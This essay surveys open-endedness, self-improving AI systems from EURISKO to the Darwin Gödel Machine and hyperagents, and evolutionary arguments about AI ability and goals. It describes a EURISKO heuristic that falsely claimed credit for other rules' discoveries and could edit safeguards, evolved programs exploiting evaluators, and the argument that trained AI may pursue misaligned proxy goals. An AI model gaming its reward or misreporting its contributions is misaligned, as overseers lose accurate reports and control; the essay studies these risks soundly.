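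### What computation cannot establish

Watching a system cannot prove that its growth will never end, because the growth might stop the next day. No general method can settle the question from the system's code either. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A program can be written to simulate another program step by step, display something new after each step, and stop if the other program stops. Its novelty ends exactly when the other program stops, so no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether its novelty will end. In particular cases, people can still prove that it won't, and this is obvious for a program that counts upward forever.

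Hernández-Orozco and colleagues study systems that adapt to an environment. They count a state as adapted if a program below some fixed length can compute the environment from it. They prove that if the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution by sophistication or two related measures, no algorithm can calculate when those states occur, or even list infinitely many of them.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a program could calculate when the i-th adapted state occurs. This program, the rules of the system and the number i would then be enough to describe that state. For infinitely many values of i, the number is random, and randomness does not count as sophistication, so all the structure is in the program and the rules, whose size is fixed. For those states, complexity can grow no faster than log log i, which is below 9 (in base 2) when i is 10^100. The complexity therefore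 keeps falling back to almost the same level, which contradicts the assumption that its growth is strong.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conclude that highly complex adapted states can exist but that no algorithm can find them. Their theorem seems to imply that a system running entirely inside a computer, with a computable environment, could not show strong open-ended evolution at all. One could run every sufficiently short program on every state, a few steps at a time, and record each state from which some program correctly works out the environment. If there were infinitely many adapted states, this procedure would list infinitely many of them, which would contradict the theorem. Their only example is consistent with this, because no computer could run it. It evolves toward the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it stops, which no algorithm can calculate in general.

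Even on the harsher reading, the result leaves a lot possible. It concerns only what happens over unlimited time, so a system could keep growing for a billion years without violating it. It applies to three measures of complexity, and the extension to similar measures is a conjecture. It allows growth with repeated large setbacks. It assumes a deterministic system with a complete description, so it does not cover machines that use true randomness or learn from the outside world.

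### Has any artificial system kept growing?

No one has yet shown that an artificial system keeps growing without people extending it. Lehman and Stanley describe PolyWorld, a simulated ecology in which flocking and foraging evolved without anyone specifying them, but its innovation seemed to slow. A later system, Geb, passed a statistical test of open-endedness based on work by Mark Bedau and Norman Packard, but it did not appear to come close to the diversity or complexity of nature. Miconi points out limitations in the Bedau-Packard statistics as a way of detecting Darwinian evolution, which makes passing the test weaker evidence of open-endedness.

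Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models are not open-ended because they train on fixed data. An observer who could model that data would eventually find nothing new in their output. This is true of an ideal observer with unlimited time, but people are not such observers. As Turing said of mathematicians and philosophers, knowing a fact does not mean knowing its consequences. The 2026 counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, for example, was new to specialists who knew the field well. A fixed model may therefore surprise people for a long time, though not forever.

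Developers also retrain their models on new data, including data from the models' interactions with people and the world. Hughes and colleagues accept that this weakens their argument. The combination of models, developers and users may well be open-ended, but because people do part of the work, its growth does not show what a machine could do alone.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to removing the need for people by letting agents rewrite the procedure that improves them. The agents got better at several kinds of task, but the tasks, the tests and the underlying language models stayed fixed. They write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement."

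## Systems that change how they improve

A system can get better at a task without getting better at improving. Samuel's checkers program improved by adjusting its weights as it played, but the rule for adjusting them stayed as Samuel had written it. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, therefore count it as an advanced learning system rather than a self-improving one.

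To test whether a system has become better at improving programs, researchers can give its old and new procedures the same weak program and the same number of attempts to improve it. If the old procedure raises the program's win rate by 10 points and the new one raises it by 20, the procedure has improved. A rising score alone is not enough evidence, because a fixed procedure can also keep producing better programs.

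### Von Neumann's threshold and Good's explosion

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine can build another that is more complex than itself. This seems impossible because the builder must contain both a full plan of the product and the tools to carry it out, which should make the builder more complex.

Von Neumann's solution, as Ren and colleagues describe it, was to separate the machinery that builds things from a symbolic description that it can copy and vary. His machine has three working parts and a tape:

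- Part A builds whatever the tape describes.
- Part B copies the tape without interpreting it.
- Part C runs A, then B, and attaches the copied tape to the new machine.

If the tape describes A, B and C, the machine makes a complete copy of itself, tape included. If the tape also describes some further device D, the machine builds a copy of itself with D added. Von Neumann concluded that below some level of complexity machines can only build simpler machines, but above it they can reproduce or build more complex ones. He admitted that his notion of complexity was vague and did not locate the threshold exactly.

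The argument proves less than it seems to, because someone still has to write the description of D. If complexity means the length of the shortest program that produces an object, the offspring is hardly more complex than its parent, because the parent's tape already held the whole plan. New designs have to come from elsewhere, such as random errors in copying the tape. Later copies inherit an error in the description of D, so such machines could evolve, but the changes need not be improvements.

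I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made a similar argument about intelligence in 1965:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. These machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
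5. Therefore, the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 3 follows from the first two. If people designed the machine and it is a better designer than they are, it can presumably design a machine better than itself. Step 4 is less secure, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. As with Turing's chains of ideas, the total stays limited if each gain is, say, half the one before, and it grows without limit if the gains do not shrink. Good's premises do not determine which will happen, and Ren and colleagues note that he offered no mathematical or algorithmic framework for the idea.

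### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built one of the first programs that could change its own rules for making discoveries. His earlier program AM had explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM apparently failed eventually because it could not discover new heuristics.

EURISKO stored each heuristic as a piece of data with separate fields for its conditions, its actions and its "worth", a numerical rating of how useful it had been. Heuristics could therefore operate on other heuristics. For example, if a rule usually wasted time but occasionally helped, another rule could create narrower versions of it for the program to try. Lenat said that for the first five years "nothing good came out of it." Progress came after he changed the representation to make heuristics easier to create and modify.

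*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the program's best-known success, winning the July 1981 national championship of a war game called Traveller. Each player designed a fleet within an imaginary budget of one trillion credits, following hundreds of pages of rules. EURISKO had refined Lenat's winning fleet through some 10,000 simulated battles. Most of the fleet's 96 ships were stationary and lightly armored, with many small weapons.

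The organizers changed the rules, but Lenat won again in 1982 with much the same strategy, after EURISKO found that a fleet could destroy its own ships. The organizers said they would abolish the tournament if the program won a third time, and Lenat stopped entering.

Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40 percent. During the runs he regularly inspected its heuristics, removed those he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1987 that EURISKO's success depended heavily on this judgment, according to Ren and colleagues. It is also unclear how much the rewriting of rules mattered. Most players probably designed their fleets with real naval battles in mind, and an ordinary search through thousands of simulated fights might have found the same swarm of small ships.

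EURISKO also showed what can go wrong when a system can alter the way it assigns credit. One of the first heuristics it wrote soon reached nearly the highest possible worth, though Lenat could not see why. Whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could edit the whole program, including any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat finally put a small amount of code where they could not change it.

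### The Gödel machine

EURISKO tried changes without knowing whether they would help. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, its own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and the rewards. Its goal is to maximize the expected sum of future rewards,

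u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

where r(t) is the reward at time t and T is the end of the machine's life. It then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher generates a possible rewrite and tries to prove that switching to it now gives a higher u than leaving the program as it is.
2. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the switch. The new program may include a different proof searcher.
3. Otherwise the search continues.

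Before the machine rewrites itself, it must prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, since it might find a better rewrite later. This requirement let Schmidhuber prove that every rewrite is the best available, given the machine's axioms, resources and definition of reward. A machine that accepted any small gain could get stuck on a mediocre design.

Even in theory, the machine will miss some improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a rewrite may be useful even if the machine cannot prove that it is. This did not trouble Schmidhuber, who argued that people cannot do much without a proof either. But people often improve things without a proof, by trying a change and keeping it if it works.

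The larger obstacle is practical. Searching through all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's machine instead tests short programs that write proofs, which can find some long proofs much sooner, but it still needs premises that imply the rewrite will help. Suppose the machine is a programming assistant built on a language model, and the rewrite gives it a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how a model with billions of weights will use it on tasks nobody has seen yet. Language models can now prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, but that ability does not supply the axioms needed to prove how a model will use a new tool.

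### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing. Their system consists of programming agents that edit their own code. Each agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the code that gives the model its instructions, tools and working routine. The agents can change the scaffold but not the model. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing a file or replacing all of it.

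The loop has six parts:

1. *Archive.* It starts with one agent and grows to include every working descendant.
2. *Parent choice.* The program picks parents at random, favoring agents that score well and have few children.
3. *Diagnosis.* A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's tests and proposes one new feature.
4. *Self-edit.* The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
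5. *Test.* The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger set.
6. *Retention.* The child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a set of program files, even if its score is low.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. One that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no children gets about 0.047. The weaker agent is therefore nearly half as likely to be chosen, which keeps unpromising lines of descent open in case they lead somewhere.

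After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in open-source Python software, up from 20.0 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full set. The gain was larger on the 50 tasks evidently in part because the chosen agent happened to suit them.

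The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a short passage instead of rewriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best. These features would not surprise a human engineer, but nobody had specified them for these agents. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would not have followed this path to it.

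Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three altered versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; latest working agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every edit, the editor could not improve, but the agents still achieved about three-fifths of the full system's gain on each test. Most of the improvement therefore did not require a better editor, though self-editing added 10 or 11 points. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The SWE-bench experiment gives more direct evidence that the evolved agents were better editors: 51.3 percent of the full system's new agents could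 still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the first agent made every edit.

The improvements did not always transfer to other language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model used in the search, the evolved scaffold raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0 to 59.5 percent. The Polyglot scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. It had evolved with a weaker model, o3-mini, and may have fixed problems that the stronger one did not have.

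A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The agents could not change the archive, the choice of parents or the diagnosis step. The design relied on editing an agent being a programming task, since improvement at a task like writing poetry would not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

### Hyperagents

A *hyperagent* combines two agents in one program that can edit all of its own code. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself. Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier system's archive but removed its fixed diagnosis step. They instructed the first meta agent simply to modify any part of the code.

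On the full Polyglot set, the hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, a gain similar to the earlier system's. The main advantage appeared in two other kinds of work. One was predicting whether machine learning conferences had accepted or rejected a paper. The other was writing reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behavior while it learns. The agents practiced on rewards for walking, and the final test asked for rewards that would make a simulated four-legged robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores from five runs, on tests that played no part in the search:

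| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

The first agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, so the rise to 0.710 overstates how much the system learned about judging papers. One evolved agent that accepted 99 percent of papers was right 49 percent of the time, so about 0.5 is a fairer starting point. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant in either task, but they matched it without anyone having to adapt them.

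The most informative experiment tested the meta agents themselves. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, and applied them to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, gave it 50 rounds to produce better graders, and measured how much the graders' accuracy improved. The median gain was 0.630 for the evolved meta agents, compared with zero for the original meta agent and for those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine.

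To find the source of this gain, they transferred each half of a hyperagent separately. The evolved meta agent with the original task agent gained 0.620, while the evolved task agent with the original meta agent gained only 0.100. This is strong evidence that the improvement procedure had itself improved, in a way that was useful beyond the tasks it evolved on.

The meta agents' code shows some of what they had learned. They had written tools to record scores and store notes between rounds. In one note, they wrote that the 55th generation was accurate about papers but too harsh, while the 64th was more balanced, and proposed combining them. In another, they wrote that a later change had gone too far and made the agent accept 94 percent of papers.

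Earlier experience mostly gave the meta agents a head start. When they could keep changing during 200 rounds of work on mathematics grading, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Starting from a grader that people had designed, the system raised accuracy on the full set of problems from 0.561 to 0.601, a useful but modest gain.

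The language model, the tasks, the evaluator and the number of rounds stayed fixed throughout, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. A side experiment let the agents change this rule, starting from random choice. In every run they developed versions of a known method that gives extra weight to rarely tried candidates. The average score across papers and robots was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' rule and 0.532 with the human-designed rule, though these differences were not statistically significant either.

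Progress leveled off within a few hundred rounds, which Zhang and colleagues think may be because the tasks and evaluator were fixed. They therefore do not regard unbounded or self-accelerating improvement as established. Their transfer test compares an original meta agent with an evolved one, so it can show improvement but not acceleration. Showing acceleration would require measuring several successive meta agents and finding that each improved on its predecessor by more than the previous one did.

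### Agents that learn from their relatives

Unlike animals, agents made of code and text can inherit what their cousins learned, and two systems from 2026 take advantage of this.

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) choose two parents at a time and let each child draw on the records of both, including their edits, failures and test results. This approach reached 71.0 percent on SWE-bench and 88.3 percent on Polyglot. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced about as many agents with the same language models reached 56.7 and 68.3 percent. The first agent had scored 20.0 percent on SWE-bench, but some of the rise came from a stronger language model, which the researchers switched to for the last third of the run.

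In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that sharing between two parents still wasted much of what a population had learned. In one run of the group-evolving system on 60 tasks, the best agent failed nine that other agents had solved. Before proposing a change, their own system compares the records of every agent that has attempted a task.

In one case it examined 17 attempts to fix a bug, of which 6 had succeeded and 10 had produced no fix. Earlier agents had allowed more retries after such failures, but this did not reliably help. Comparing the attempts showed the cause was that an agent could finish without checking whether it had produced anything, so the next child added that check.

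With the same models and number of rounds, this system scored 72.1 percent on SWE-bench and 96.7 percent on Polyglot, compared with 68.9 and 90.8 percent for the group-evolving system. It also processed 36 and 59 percent less text, respectively. The comparison rests on only two runs per system on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot, but on both benchmarks the new system's weakest run beat the older system's strongest. The new system is less like biological evolution, since much of the useful information no longer passes from parent to child. The result also shows that people can still improve the outer procedure considerably, as neither system's agents discovered this way of sharing experience themselves.

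### AI companies and their next models

All these agents rely on a language model that they cannot change. Zhang and colleagues suggested that agents could eventually rewrite the programs that train their own models, but left this for later because training costs so much. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) took a small step in that direction. One agent edits the code of an optimizer that contains a trainable neural network, and a second agent edits both the first agent and itself. The system retrains the network after each change. It found optimizers that outperformed recent human designs, but it did not change the language model behind the agents.

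AI companies can close this loop because they own the models and can train new ones. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time was a small example. Savings of that size do not produce an explosion, because even if every model shortened its successor's training by another 1 percent, ten generations would save less than 10 percent in total.

In their work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues argued that automating AI research, if done safely, would speed up development and bring its benefits much sooner. In later work on hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues warned that self-modifying systems could change far faster than people can audit them.

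The case for acceleration is that a company can change everything the experiments above held fixed, including the model's weights, its training data and the tests. It can also run many copies of a model that does good research at once, and replace them all when it has a better one.

One difficulty is that research is hard to score. Much of AI research is deciding which experiments to run and what their results mean, and no evaluator scores those decisions quickly. Even AlphaEvolve's users, who had a program to score every candidate, needed many months to work out what the program should measure.

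A second difficulty is that speeding up one part of a job leaves the others as slow as before. Suppose writing code takes 40 percent of the time needed to develop a model. If AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole project takes 64 percent as long, which makes it about 1.6 times faster. Even instantaneous coding would make it only about 1.7 times faster.

These bottlenecks may not last. Models might learn to choose better experiments, or to get the same information from experiments that take less time and compute, and then the slow parts would speed up too. Good's machine would already have these skills, since he defined it as surpassing people at every intellectual activity, not only at writing code. But even his machine would have to wait for its experiments to finish. If a training run takes three months, a cleverer designer can get the answer sooner only by finding a smaller run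 that predicts the same result. The speed of the loop may therefore depend as much on how well small experiments predict large ones as on how capable the models become.

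## What biological evolution does and does not show about machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. One reason to think people could build such a machine is that biological evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so we might expect engineers, who can plan, to do at least as well.

A more worrying argument from evolution concerns goals. Natural selection favored reproduction, yet it produced people who use contraception. Similarly, training a machine to be helpful might produce one with a different goal. A person can accept either argument and reject the other.

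### The argument from ability

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Moravec (1978) compared building an intelligent machine with learning to fly. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an airplane, and within decades of the first airplane people had far surpassed them. Moravec inferred more generally that if something has evolved naturally, designing an equally good version is not impossibly difficult.

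The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a standard form in 2010. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. Therefore, people can probably produce it before long.

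"Human-level" here means matching or exceeding human performance in virtually every kind of thinking that matters to us.

Few scientists would reject premise 1. Premise 2 claims both that human-level AI is possible and that it will come soon, and evolution supports the first claim much better than the second. Nobody in 1500 could have learned from birds that airplanes were four centuries away. Moravec estimated that computers were up to a million times too slow, but he thought engineers could close that gap in ten years and might achieve human equivalence in the 1980s.

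Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways to defend premise 2. One is to argue that a blind process solved the problem, so it cannot be extremely difficult, and clever engineers will probably solve it too. This argument needs separate evidence that engineers are good at such problems. But someone confident enough in engineers does not need to appeal to evolution, because engineers might also solve problems that evolution could not.

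The other defense is that people could repeat evolution on a fast enough computer. This requires no insight into how minds work, but it takes an enormous amount of computation.

Both defenses assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. The fact that it evolved on Earth is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

### Why success on Earth proves little

In a universe with a billion planets that have life, intelligence might appear on nine planets in ten if it evolves easily, producing 900 million civilizations. If it is hard to evolve, it might appear on one planet in ten million, producing 100. In both cases, every civilization that studies its own past will find that evolution produced intelligence. Astronomers on any of the 100 planets in the second case would therefore be wrong to conclude that intelligence evolves easily because it evolved on their own planet.

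This is an *observation selection effect*, because planets where intelligence didn't evolve have no observers. The effect has its full force only if there are enough planets for intelligence to evolve somewhere, whether it is easy or hard to evolve. If the universe had only one planet with life, the appearance of intelligence there would be strong evidence that it evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom's example, in which intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, requires a universe vastly larger than the part we can see.

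Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all observers of a suitable kind. Every evolved observer in either universe sees that evolution succeeded, so seeing it yourself does not favor either hypothesis.

The *self-indication assumption* adds that your own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. The easy universe has nine million times as many civilizations as the hard one, so if the two seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds under this assumption are now about nine million to one in favor of easy intelligence.

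In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the self-indication assumption makes our existence favor easy intelligence over hard intelligence by a factor of 10^1000. Someone who accepts the assumption should therefore dismiss even evidence that favors hard intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. The assumption also implies certainty that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if we initially give this any chance. Some philosophers accept these results, but anyone who finds them unreasonable needs evidence that does not depend on the assumption.

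### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved among the observers' own ancestors, but not that clever animals evolved on other branches of their planet's family tree, so these animals are better evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains, good memories and some tool use. Some crows and elephants also use tools, and their lines split from the human line about 300 million and 100 million years ago, respectively.

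Moravec had already used such cases to argue that intelligence is easier to build than people assume. He described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. After many failed attempts and trips back to its lair, the octopus wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. He also described Indian elephants that stuffed mud into the bells around their necks before going out at night to steal bananas.

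These cases make it unlikely that going from a simple nervous system to complex learning takes extraordinary luck. They leave other possibilities open:

- The animals may behave intelligently by methods that could never grow into human intelligence, just as a chess program's methods do not extend to other kinds of thinking.
- All these lineages inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so the neuron itself might have been a stroke of luck. (Some biologists now think that comb jellies evolved neurons separately, which would make this less likely.)
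- An obscure gene in the common ancestor might have made later brains possible. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use proteins called opsins that an early ancestor already had.
- Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, so the last stretch might be the hard one.

The last possibility is hard to test. People have wiped out many species, including every other hominid, and they occupy the niche that another technological species would need. The first technological species might have prevented others from emerging, so observers could expect to find no others even if the last stretch were easy.

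### What the timing shows

The timing of evolution gives some information about that last stretch. A step is *hard* if it would take longer on average than the period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, then among the few planets that complete them all within a habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is about (t/T)^n.

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so the fraction of that total time already elapsed, t/T, is about 0.8. Shulman and Bostrom report a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that only 21 percent of planets that complete seven hard steps would do so as early as Earth did. With 100 hard steps, fewer than one in a billion would. A long series of lucky accidents is therefore very unlikely under this model. The model also implies that probably no more than one hard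 step has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

The timing limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one is. Hanson compared evolution to someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. In those cases, a lock that would normally take a million years to pick would usually have taken 12 to 18 minutes. A single step that succeeds on one planet in 10^1000 could therefore leave the same record as one that succeeds on one in ten.

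The physicist Brandon Carter used the same dates to argue that intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved in much less than four billion years, its appearance on Earth would be unusually late. The typical time could be close to the lifetime of a star like the Sun, but nothing known about biology would explain that coincidence. Carter concluded that the typical time is probably far longer, and that most planets do not produce intelligence before their stars die. This conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that the typical time could be almost anything.

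Where in evolution a hard step occurred matters to engineers. If it was the origin of life or of complex cells, they can skip it, because a computer does not need a metabolism. If it was something about how neurons form a mind, they may face the same difficulty. The evidence from animals and from timing makes extreme luck less likely in the later period, which matters most for AI. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not cripple the argument from ability, but they find only moderate support for it without the self-indication assumption.

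### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computation it would take to evolve intelligence again, assuming it was not too hard to evolve the first time. They count only the computation needed to simulate nervous systems, because engineers would not have to repeat everything evolution did.

They start with 10^19 insects and generously give each one 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly. That makes 10^24 neurons, and they multiply by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations with a very simple model and over a million with a realistic one. More abstract models might need only one operation, and the most detailed about 10^10. Running a billion years of this in a single year would take, by their estimate, between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. (Their own ingredients seem to put the low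 end nearer 10^34.)

The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16 operations per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so reaching even the low estimate would take a century.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate, expressed as a total. She assumed that the typical ancestor resembled a small worm whose nervous system performs about 10^4 operations per second, that about 10^21 such animals were alive at a time, and that 10^16 seconds have passed since the first neurons appeared. Multiplying these numbers gives 10^41 operations.

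Over one year, Shulman and Bostrom's range totals between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations. Cotra's figure is near the bottom of that range because the worms in her estimate take so little computation to simulate.

Both estimates leave out the world the animals live in. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* includes an exchange about whether the animals would need a detailed physical environment or could play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Each of Cotra's worms takes 10^4 operations per second. If simulating each worm's surroundings took 10^6, the total would rise about a hundredfold, to 10^43. If evolution needs a million planets on average for one success, the simulation would also need a million runs on average, which would multiply the total again.

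Other considerations reduce the estimate. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of its power went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. A designer could select for intelligence directly, using tests that gradually become harder. Shulman and Bostrom think such efficiencies could lower the estimate by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but know of no good way to decide which. These estimates are therefore too uncertain to show whether repeating evolution is feasible.

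In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the record of artificial evolution. He found that nobody had evolved nontrivial software from scratch without human intervention, and he attributed this to the amount of computation required. He added that the space of working programs is "very large and discrete", so a search has no smooth gradient to follow.

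Later successes such as AlphaEvolve do not refute Yampolskiy's conclusion, because these systems start from programs that people wrote and use models trained on human code. But they make his conclusion less important, because engineers who want capable software have no reason to start from nothing.

### How learning from text avoids the cost

Language models became highly capable with a tiny fraction of the computation in these estimates. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each fragment of text. The 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion fragments, so its training took about 4 × 10^25 operations.

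| Process | Total operations |
|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 (Cotra) | 10^24 |
| Training the largest Llama 3.1 model | 4 × 10^25 |
| Evolution of nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| Evolution of nervous systems (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |

Even a model that used a hundred times as much computation as Llama would use less than one ten-trillionth of Cotra's figure for evolution.

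Text already contains much of what evolution and human culture took so long to produce. Evolution had to produce animals that could see, remember, cooperate and talk before anyone could write down a proof or a recipe. A language model is trained on such writing, so it can learn arithmetic without generations of selection for the ability to add.

Gradient descent also saves a great deal of computation because it gets more information from each test. In nature, testing one set of genes can take a whole human life, or about 10^24 operations, and the result is the number of children left. Training Llama on one fragment of text takes about 2 × 10^12 operations and yields a correction for every weight.

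*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares the size of the human genome with the size of Llama's weights. All the information that natural selection accumulated for building a human had to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes, and each generation could add only a handful of bits. Llama's weights take up about a thousand times as much space, if each weight occupies two bytes.

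Today's models do not show that a rerun of evolution would work, since they were trained on a large body of writing that exists only because intelligent beings had already evolved. They do make Moravec's original argument less necessary. He had to argue from evolved animals because nobody had built an intelligent machine, but people can now judge what machines can do by looking at machines, including one that solved the invariant subspace problem.

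### The argument about goals

Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, gave the best-known recent version of the argument about goals in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An essay on the book's website, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, uses squirrels to explain the reasoning. A squirrel that understood winter, starvation and mating could store nuts as part of a plan to have descendants. But such planning requires a sophisticated brain, and the squirrels' ancestors had to survive the winter without one. Selection instead produced an urge to hoard nuts.

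The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection keeps whatever helps an animal reproduce, and a simple urge is easier to evolve than an understanding of reproduction.
2. It therefore produced animals that want proxies for reproductive success, such as sweet food.
3. The proxies stopped working well when people gained new options, such as candy and contraception.
4. Gradient descent also keeps whatever internal mechanism most easily improves the score.
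5. A trained AI will therefore probably want proxies too, and these will diverge from its makers' intentions as it becomes more capable.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI would pursue something that seems pointless to us and cause human extinction as a side effect.

Beavers use the sound of running water as a proxy for a leak. They plug holes when they hear it, but they ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced. In the wild, the sound and the leak occur together, so selection did not separate them. Training data can be ambiguous in the same way. If people approve of an answer whenever it helps them, the data fit "do what helps" and "do what wins approval" equally well, and only a new situation where the two differ will reveal which one the model learned.

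This failure differs from those in which evolved programs exploited their evaluators. The program that returned an empty list did badly at the intended task from the start, and a better test would have caught it. No test in the beaver's usual surroundings would reveal a fault in its instinct. Similarly, a designer could measure performance perfectly during training and still produce a machine with the wrong goal.

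### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that human evolution and AI training differ too much for one to be evidence about the other. He was mainly disputing the prediction that AI systems' abilities will suddenly leap ahead while the methods for controlling them stop working, but his argument also applies to predictions about their goals.

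Evolution shapes people in two stages. Genes set up a brain and its reward system, and the brain then learns from experience. Pope estimates that a brain makes more than a billion small updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one update per generation. Genes therefore affect what a person wants only indirectly. AI training has no such intermediate stage, because gradient descent directly changes the network that will do the work.

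Evolution gave people brains that find sugar rewarding, and those who love ice cream learned to love it by eating it. Evolution did not train them on fruit and then release them into a world with ice cream. Pope concludes that ancient and modern people are the results of two training runs with the same starting design and different data, rather than one trained system in two environments. Their different behavior therefore doesn't show that a finished AI will change its behavior when it meets something new.

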